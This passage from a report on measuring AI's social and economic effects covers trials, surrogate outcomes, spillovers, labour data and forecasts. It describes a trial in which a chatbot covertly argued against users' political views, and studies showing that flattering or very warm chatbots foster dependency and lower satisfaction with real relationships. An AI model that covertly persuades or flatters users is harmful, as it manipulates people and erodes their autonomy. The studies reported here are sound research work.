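Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI didn't help. They are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

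Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% kept a cell culture growing, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The share of people who reached a given step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Eight weeks of work would have produced almost no information if the researchers had not recorded partial progress. A pilot study large enough to show how rarely beginners succeed would have helped even more.

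The researchers used models without the usual filters against dangerous requests, so the public versions might have helped less. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Much stronger models have appeared since the trial ended in August 2025. The trial's estimate is therefore a baseline for novices using the models of that summer, and a poor guide to what a skilled team could do now.

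### Companionship and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large trial of daily conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

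People who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so long conversations may be bad for people, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk longer. Average loneliness across all participants fell slightly. Since every group had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the drop.

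The researchers assigned the voices at random, and people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. A design choice can therefore raise usage by about 40%. The voice groups also did better than the text group on several outcomes after the researchers adjusted for time spent talking. That result is less certain, because the voices changed how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of randomising.

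Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but these were their own judgements of how the chatbot had affected them.

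A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people can reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. The standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ, and a rise of 0.1 would move an average person from the middle of the group to above about 54% of it. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 3,100 people in total, although surveying each person several times reduces that number. Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect but only weak evidence about whether there is a small one.

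The trial by Kirk and colleagues was about twice as large as OpenAI's. They adjusted the internal activity of an existing model to create five levels of warmth and tested each on roughly 400 people. The warmer versions made people sadder when each week's conversations ended. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. After a month, the effects of warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations.

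An average like that can hide people who do badly. In this trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependency. Compared with cold versions, warm versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people exposed, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. Among 100 million users, one in 23 would be more than four million people. The pattern comes from participants' weekly and daily ratings and is not a diagnosis, but a developer choosing a chatbot's personality would want to know about it.

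Flattery from a chatbot seems to make people slightly less satisfied with their real social contact. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory. In a separate experiment, 500 people could try all three chatbots, and 55% chose the flattering one. A developer that let users vote on a chatbot's style could therefore choose one that makes them less satisfied with their friends.

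Unlike these trials, which all gave people a chatbot, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away, which is possible only after release. In the trial, 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the comparison group, one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had gone back to asking friends and colleagues for help. The effect was larger among people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people most attached to it.

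These results conflict less than they seem to. Using a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day for a month probably has little effect on the average person's loneliness. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, studied people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had already made it part of their routines. A trial before release can't include people like this, because nobody has had time to form habits around the new capability.

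The evidence for effects over a year is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about 12 months apart. People who remained heavily engaged with the chatbots spent less time with others and had lower wellbeing. But participants were not randomly assigned to use the service, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. Because the randomised trials all lasted only weeks, assessors also need ways to predict later outcomes from early ones.

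### Persuasion in ordinary use

Experiments on persuasion usually pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. They show how persuasive such a conversation is, but not how often people would have one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

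The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

Differences in exposure explain a factor of about two in this tenfold difference. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so its effect on the people it reached was about 0.07 (0.034 divided by 0.51), which is still only a fifth of 0.36. The remaining factor of five is probably because the covert arguments were short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

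After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had met an argument, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggestions of economic topics to the chatbot. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. A company has further reason for caution, because people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

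Velez and colleagues conclude that assessors should measure both how often persuasive content reaches users and how much it affects them when it does. They add that even small shifts could matter in a close election. A company might also make a model more persuasive by training it than by giving it a short instruction. Participants in this trial knew that they might meet persuasive material. The reassuring finding about exposure does not carry over to voice cloning, because a fraudster chooses whom to call and what to talk about.

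### Before or after release

None of these trials tested a finished product before its developer released it. Several did test altered versions that the public had never used.

| Trial | People and length | Already in use | Made for the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153, eight weeks | Most of the AI models | Access without safety filters |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | ChatGPT | Two altered voice modes |
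| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Replika | No new version |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | The underlying Llama model | Versions with different levels of warmth |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Chatbots that flatter users | Flattering, neutral and challenging versions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | ChatGPT and other assistants | Software to block them |
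| Velez and colleagues | 3,160, eight weeks after a four-week start | The underlying models | A chatbot with covert instructions |

Products designed to affect people's feelings have also been released first and tested in trials later. Flourish, a wellbeing app, launched in 2024, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of it with US college students. Yet developers evidently have staff who can run such trials. OpenAI employees helped to run the ChatGPT trial. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek advice daily for five days from models that were or were not personalised to them.

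A practical advantage of testing before release is that the comparison group can't get the new capability elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues had to block more than thirty AI assistants. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on their devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study.

Developers can fairly object that trials are slow. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. A trial stays useful for longer if it varies one property, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. They scored 100 existing models on the same scale and found that the typical model of 2025 was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A developer could score a new model the same way to get a first idea of its effects, provided that people respond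 to warmth in a newer model much as they did in the older one.

### Rare harms and wider trials

Suppose 1,000 people try a voice-cloning app and none is seriously harmed. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero. If each person independently has a probability *p* of being harmed, the probability that all *n* people escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. For 1,000 people, the limit is 0.3%, or 300,000 people among 100 million users.

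| People in the trial, none harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6 million |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to Kirk and colleagues' harm button. None of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation pressed it for anything except technical trouble, so the rate of harm that users would report could still be as high as 0.15% a month, or 150,000 people among 100 million. This limit doesn't cover harms that users don't notice, that take longer than a month to appear, or that mainly affect people unlike the volunteers.

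Harms that also happen without AI are even harder to detect. If 1% of people would have a severe depressive episode during a trial anyway, and a chatbot raises that to 1.3%, it again harms an extra 300,000 people out of 100 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each group. They would need fewer if they recruited people at high risk, but those are the people they have most reason to protect.

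One proposal is to start with a few people and add more in stages, as drug trials do. Drug developers typically start with 20 to 100 volunteers, continue with a few hundred patients and then test the drug on up to about 3,000. The early stages are designed to detect common or immediate harms while few people are exposed, and the later ones to detect rarer or slower harms. A voice-cloning developer might begin with 50 adults copying their own voices under supervision for a week. It could then run randomized trials with 500 people for a month and 3,000 for six months, including patients who are losing their speech. Before each stage, it would write down which results would let it continue.

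Staged trials suit AI less well than drugs in some ways. A drug stays the same from one stage to the next, but a developer may improve its model every few weeks, and after a major change it should repeat at least the smallest stage. A trial with three thousand scattered users also can't show how a bank or a town changes when everyone has the capability, so studying those spillovers requires different methods. Adding participants doesn't shorten the wait for an effect that takes two years to appear. Even so, staged trials would catch a harm that affects one user in twenty before millions of people were exposed to it, with a modest delay to release.

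### Simulated conversations as a first screen

Trials with people are too slow and expensive to run on every version of every model. A cheaper first step is to have one AI system play the user in a conversation with the model under test, and another mark the transcript. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) does this on a large scale. It turns findings from research on people into 809 measures of behaviour, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks, and labels each behaviour as good or bad for the user. For example, helping a student to reason towards an answer counts as good.

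The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, six per measure for each model. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of cases, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour just 16.3% of the time. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart at avoiding harmful behaviour but only 15.9 apart at being helpful, so a developer could learn a good deal from the half of the test that covers harmful behaviour. However, the rankings changed with the simulated user's age and the weight given to each measure.

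Human experts reviewed a sample of the automated verdicts, and their majority view matched the verdict in 83.3% of cases. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.667, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of measures, but the experts disagreed with about one verdict in six, so a developer shouldn't rely on the verdict for any single conversation.

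The experts checked whether the automated judge had read the transcripts correctly, but not whether the behaviour in them would harm anyone. Transcripts of simulated users cannot show this, because a simulated user does not become lonelier, stop phoning a friend or lose a skill through lack of practice. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) note in *CIRCLE*, a guide to evaluating AI in real settings, that the delusions some people develop during heavy chatbot use also build up over many interactions.

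Simulation also requires assumptions about much of what a trial would measure. The scenario's writer decides that the user will ask about politics, but in Velez and colleagues' trial the chatbot raised its subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The writer also sets the user's skill level, although lack of skill may explain why models that beat experts on written tests gave so little help to the beginners in Hong and colleagues' study.

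Researchers could test how well simulation predicts effects on people by running ImpactBench on Kirk and colleagues' five levels of warmth and checking whether attachment is also highest at the moderate level. Until somebody does this kind of comparison, the sensible use of a simulated test is to choose what to try on people. For instance, the low scores for learning are a good reason to run a trial in which some students use the model for a term and all of them sit the final exam without it.

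## Estimating effects over years and across the economy

A trial in which students use an AI system for one term can't show how well they will write five years later, or what employers will do once every applicant has used the same system. Assessors have to estimate both from what the trial measured, and they need different methods for each.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have long used *surrogate outcomes*, which they measure early to predict outcomes that take years. For example, measuring survival in a cancer trial could take many years, so researchers often measure whether tumours shrink and predict survival from that.

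Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into a single prediction. The method needs two sets of data. One is the new trial, which records who got the treatment and how they did early on, but ends too soon to record the late outcome. The other comes from the past and records both early and late outcomes for a different group of people. The calculation has three steps:

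1. In the past data, estimate h(s) = E[Y | S = s], which is the average late outcome Y among people whose early outcomes S had the value s.
2. Apply h to everyone in the trial, which gives each person a predicted late outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer wants to know whether a new writing assistant will weaken its users' own writing. In a two-month randomised trial, the assistant raises reliance on software by 0.2 standard deviations. In data on older writing tools, each extra standard deviation of reliance is associated with writing skill 0.3 standard deviations lower a year later. The predicted loss is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average writer from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Researchers would have to follow about 8,700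 people for a year to detect a loss that small directly, but they could detect the change in reliance with about 800 people in two months.

The prediction is correct only under three conditions. First, the comparison within the trial must be fair, which randomising ensures. Second, the early outcomes must capture every route by which the treatment affects the late outcome, a condition called *surrogacy*. If the assistant also leads people to read less, and reading less harms their writing, a measure of reliance will miss that part of the loss. Surrogacy also fails if something unmeasured, such as a busy job, makes people both rely on software and practise less. Third, early outcomes must predict late ones equally well in the trial and in the past data, a condition called *comparability*.

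Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people and followed them for nine years. They set aside the later Riverside results and used data on 13,725 people from three other places to build an index that predicted later employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. Using the first six quarters of Riverside data, the index predicted that training would raise the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.1 percentage points; the true figure was 6.4. Assuming that the early gain would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

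This impressive result depended on having enough early data. With only the first quarter of data, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points. The result also depended heavily on the assumptions. If surrogacy might fail in any way, the same six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Researchers can't check surrogacy or comparability from the two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome.

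A wider test gave less accurate results. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the method to nine trials in poorer countries that measured the effects of programmes such as cash grants and deworming 5 to 20 years later. The index understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the researchers had not measured some of the ways the programmes affected later outcomes. An error of that size in either direction would put the loss in the writing example between 0.01 and 0.11. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but all nine programmes were meant to help people, so the test doesn't show whether the method would understate or overstate a harm.

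A new AI capability could violate the conditions in several ways. Somebody who relied on a spellchecker still had to compose every sentence, so data on older tools may understate how quickly skill fades when software writes the whole essay. If the true figure were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the predicted loss would double. People also keep using an AI system, whereas a job-training course ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that most earlier work on surrogates concerned short treatments, and it develops a version for treatments that continue. Even with that version, evaluators have to account for a developer changing the model every few months.

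### How often short trials mislead

Online platforms have the most experience estimating long-term effects, since they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

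The exceptions are mostly changes that trade quality for immediate engagement. Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people fewer and more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but more than the control group a year later. An AI system that flatters its users might well have the same effect as clickbait, increasing use at first and reducing it later.

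The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. At the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after one year could be more than double the effect after two months.

The best predictor of a long-term outcome is often the same outcome measured early. Sigerson and colleagues list new products and radical changes among the cases where this works poorly, and these are the cases that matter when assessing new capabilities. They also warn that some predictors stop working once a company tries to raise them directly. For example, if people who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a company could send everyone a notification on the seventh day. More people would return that day, but they might be no more likely to stay.

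This experience is a limited guide to harm because the platforms were mostly predicting activity and revenue, and someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot would count as a success on both measures. Companies also stop experiments that go badly, so they have few long records of bad outcomes. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking the surrogates. A developer therefore has good reason to keep following participants in its early trials after the release decision.

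### When one person's gain is another's loss

Even a ten-year trial could give the wrong answer if its participants compete with one another. Suppose a hypothetical market has a fixed number of customers, 100 for each seller on average. Sellers who get an AI assistant become 20% more attractive to customers, but nobody buys more than before. The table shows what happens as more sellers get the assistant.

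| Sellers with the assistant | Customers per seller with it | Customers per seller without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 118 | 98 | 100 |
| 50% | 109 | 91 | 100 |
| 90% | 102 | 85 | 100 |
| All | 100 | – | 100 |

A trial comparing sellers with and without the assistant would find a 20% advantage in every row where both exist. Yet the market as a whole gains nothing, and once every seller has the assistant, each has 100 customers again but also pays for the software. The fall from 100 to 85 customers among sellers without the assistant is a *spillover*, an effect that some people's use of a system has on people outside the treated group.

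To measure spillovers, researchers can randomise in two stages. They first randomly assign towns or markets different shares of people to treat, then choose by lot who gets the treatment in each one. They estimate the spillover by comparing untreated people in heavily treated towns with people in towns where nobody was treated. They estimate the total effect by comparing towns where everyone was treated with towns where nobody was.

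Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design in France (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). In each of 235 local areas, they offered job-hunting help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible educated young people. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than eligible people in the same area who were not. But the gain didn't last, and part of it came at the expense of those not offered help, particularly where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit.

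Spillovers can also be good. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya, in a trial covering 653 villages. They treated two thirds of the villages in some clusters and one third in others. The recipients spent much of the money locally, so households and businesses that received nothing benefited too. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, and prices hardly rose. A trial that only compared recipients with their neighbours would have missed much of the benefit.

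The main drawback is that the trial needs many places. People in one town share employers, schools and local news, so each extra person from the same town adds less information. If *m* is the number of people per town and ρ measures how alike people in the same town are, from 0 to 1, the trial gives as much information as an ordinary trial whose size is the total number of people divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 towns of 100 people and ρ = 0.05, 2,000 people provide as much information as about 336 would in an ordinary trial. Doubling the number of people in each town raises that to only about 365, while doubling the number of towns raises it to about 672.

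Towns are also the wrong unit of comparison for many AI capabilities. A fraudster with a voice-cloning app can phone anybody in the country, so the harm would spread to the untreated towns and the comparison would understate it. Researchers need groups whose members deal mostly with one another. A freelance platform could randomly assign an AI assistant by language across many languages, so that, for instance, all its Danish translators get it and none of its Finnish translators do. This would show whether the assistant raises translators' total earnings or only shifts work between them. School districts might be suitable groups for measuring effects on learning. Nobody has an equivalent for capabilities that affect the whole world at once, so assessors have to rely on indirect economic evidence for them.

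### Tasks and usage

One kind of indirect evidence is *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues set out an influential measure in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). For each task listed for US occupations, people and an AI model judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time needed without loss of quality. The researchers estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

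Assessors can estimate exposure before release, since the raters need only a description of the capability. But an exposure score doesn't show whether AI would help workers or replace them. If AI halves the length of a support call, a company could halve its staff or answer twice as many calls, and the exposure score would be the same either way.

Researchers can use payroll records to check whether employment has changed in the occupations rated as most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The falls were concentrated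 in occupations where AI mostly automates work instead of assisting with it, an important distinction that a simple exposure score would have missed.

These are relative figures, so they have the same weakness as the comparison between sellers. If some young people who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs, the gap between the two groups would grow by more than the number of jobs lost. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects in the United States may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment, so an assessor who watched only for layoffs could miss much of the change.

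Usage data show what people do with AI. For the first Anthropic Economic Index report, in February 2025, Anthropic used an automated system to match about a million conversations with its Claude models to occupational tasks. About 37% of the conversations involved tasks from computing and mathematical jobs. In roughly 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic classified 57% of the use as assisting people and 43% as automating their work.

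The figures cover one company's customers, and a conversation doesn't show whether anybody used the answer or lost work because of it. A more basic problem is that nobody has used a new capability before its release, so the best assessors can do is study the nearest existing one. To anticipate how people would use voice cloning, they could study how customers of older speech software divide their time between audiobooks, advertisements and customer service. They would learn little about fraud this way, because fraudsters have no reason to use a service that analyses their conversations.

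### Models of the whole economy

Economists also try to estimate how AI's effects on tasks will change total output. The simplest method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will change by the average cost saving on those tasks. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that within ten years businesses will profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy, and that costs on those tasks will fall by about 14.4%. The estimated productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over the whole decade.

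The estimate depends most on the share of tasks AI takes over. If AI took over half of all tasks at the same saving, the gain would be about 7%. The method leaves out products that don't exist yet and any speedup in research from AI, which are the main reasons other people expect much faster growth.

Predictions of AI's effect on economic growth vary enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several with the historical trend in world output, which is growth of about 2.07% a year. They include Acemoglu's modest boost, a boost of 7% over ten years (about 0.68% a year), and growth of 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Over ten years, the world economy would grow to about 1.2 times its starting size at the historical rate and nearly 14 times at 30% a year. This range is too wide to be useful for predicting the effects of a particular release,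 but it shows which assumptions people need to argue about.

An assessor can still do Acemoglu's calculation for one capability. If voice cloning affected tasks worth 0.2% of the economy and cut their cost by 30%, it would raise productivity by 0.06%. But the calculation would leave out money lost to fraud and the time people spend checking that a caller is real. Output can also keep growing until shortly before a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, has said he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until it does. Economic models are therefore most useful for risks to jobs and incomes, and assessors need other evidence for other risks.

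### Simulated markets

Some capabilities will mostly affect markets through AI agents, systems that search, negotiate and buy on somebody's behalf. Researchers can study these before release by letting the agents trade with one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an environment Microsoft built where agents representing customers and businesses find each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because the researchers invent the customers, they know what each one wants and can calculate how well the market serves those customers.

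In the experiments, the best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search system found the right businesses for them. They did much worse when they had more options. All the models also tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would have good reason to spend money on speed instead of on their products. A test of a single agent might well miss this, because the harm depends on how businesses respond to the agents.

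*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes simulating AI markets over many rounds. Users' preferences and each system's share of the traffic change between rounds, so a small early advantage can grow into a dominant position. This addresses long-term effects more directly than simulating a single round of trading.

Both share a weakness with simulated conversations in that researchers have to decide how the simulated people behave. Small changes in the rule for when users switch could decide whether one company ends up with the whole market. Researchers could test a simulator by giving it the starting conditions of a market whose history they know, such as online travel booking, and checking whether it roughly reproduces that history.

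### The record of forecasts

Where the other methods give no clear answer, assessors can ask people to forecast. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gathered predictions from economists, AI experts and the general public. The experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Better forecasts of capabilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Trials in whole markets and careful tracking of jobs would probably reduce it more.

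Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Almost everyone had expected capabilities to improve more slowly than they did, and superforecasters, who have the best record of forecasting world events, were among the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

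Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and there has been none. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, since young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. But large economies rarely change much in 18 months, so the forecast was easy to get right and is weak evidence that the same people could predict the next ten years.

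Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual revenue was around $65 billion.

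All of these forecasts cover the same short boom, so their errors are closely related and a few dozen results provide much less evidence than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how reliable its methods are. They also recommend asking conditional questions, because a decision-maker needs to know how an action would change the outcome. For example, a developer deciding whether to release voice cloning needs two probabilities of a surge in telephone fraud next year, one if it releases the capability and one if it doesn't.

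AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Some evidence from economics is encouraging. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models read study plans and predicted 3,068 effects from 39 papers. They did substantially better than a guess of zero or the average effect from other papers. Their stated uncertainty was about right, and the effects they were least sure of were harder to predict.

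To decide which trials to run, assessors could have a model predict the result of each candidate, then fund those where the prediction is most uncertain and the possible harm is serious. They should be more careful about accepting a prediction in place of a trial, because a model has less relevant evidence when a capability is unlike anything in past studies. Using a developer's own model to assess its product would also create a conflict of interest.

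### Call centres

Customer support is a good test of economic forecasts because people have been predicting its automation for years and the work suits language models well. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said customer support would be "totally gone". Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* mentions forecasts ranging from the loss of a few per cent of call centre jobs to the loss of half within a decade.

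The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that.

A steady decline that removed half the jobs in ten years would have removed about 16% by now. The actual decline is about a third of that, and at the same average rate, roughly a fifth of the jobs would go within the decade. However, the most recent quarter had the steepest fall so far, so the average rate may underestimate future losses. Altman's prediction looks badly wrong so far, but actual losses could exceed the lower forecasts within a few years.

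It is also uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. Revelio Labs notes that call centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. This rules out a general slump as the cause, but companies may also have cut support staff for reasons specific to call centres, such as better websites and apps.

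Figures for single countries can give the opposite impression. In August 2026, Sellers reported that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines was still growing. This may be because AI makes it easier to sell services across languages (Fortune, 2026). An early translation tool on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with labour. If so, companies may have moved some of the new jobs in Manila from richer countries, just as the sellers with AI assistants took customers from those without. An assessor who looked only at the Philippines would then miss the losses elsewhere and conclude that AI was good for call centre workers.

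Even an accurate forecast of the number of jobs would have missed much of what happened to the workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. To predict harm to workers, an assessment therefore needs to forecast their later earnings as well as the number of jobs. The job-training study in Riverside suggests that a year and a half of early records might be enough to start forecasting earnings.

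## Limited release as an experiment

In a *limited release*, the developer lets a restricted group use a new capability for real work, partly to learn its effects. The banks, hospitals and other organisations that deal with those users have to respond to what they do with it, which doesn't happen in most trials.

Companies often release products gradually just because they lack the computing power to serve everybody. A developer that wants to learn from a limited release has to decide in advance who gets access, what to measure, which results would lead it to widen or end access, and what other people should do with the extra time before a wider release.

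Suppose a developer offers voice cloning to the patients of ten speech clinics for six months. It could record how often relatives hang up on the cloned voice, how long clinics spend checking consent, and whether anyone misuses a patient's voice. It might promise in writing to add 100 clinics if there is no serious misuse, and to switch the service off if someone copies a voice without consent and the clinic can't trace the copy within a day. Without that promise, the developer could treat almost any result as a reason to go ahead. Meanwhile, local banks could try out replacements for voice checks, since the delay would only postpone the harm if they did nothing.

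Choosing the group involves a trade-off between safety and information. Speech clinics are a safe choice because their patients are unlikely to be fraudsters, but for the same reason the release would reveal very little about fraud.

### GPT-2

An early attempt at this was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI feared that people would misuse the larger versions, so it published the model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February to the full 1.5 billion in November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and to use findings from smaller models in decisions about larger ones.

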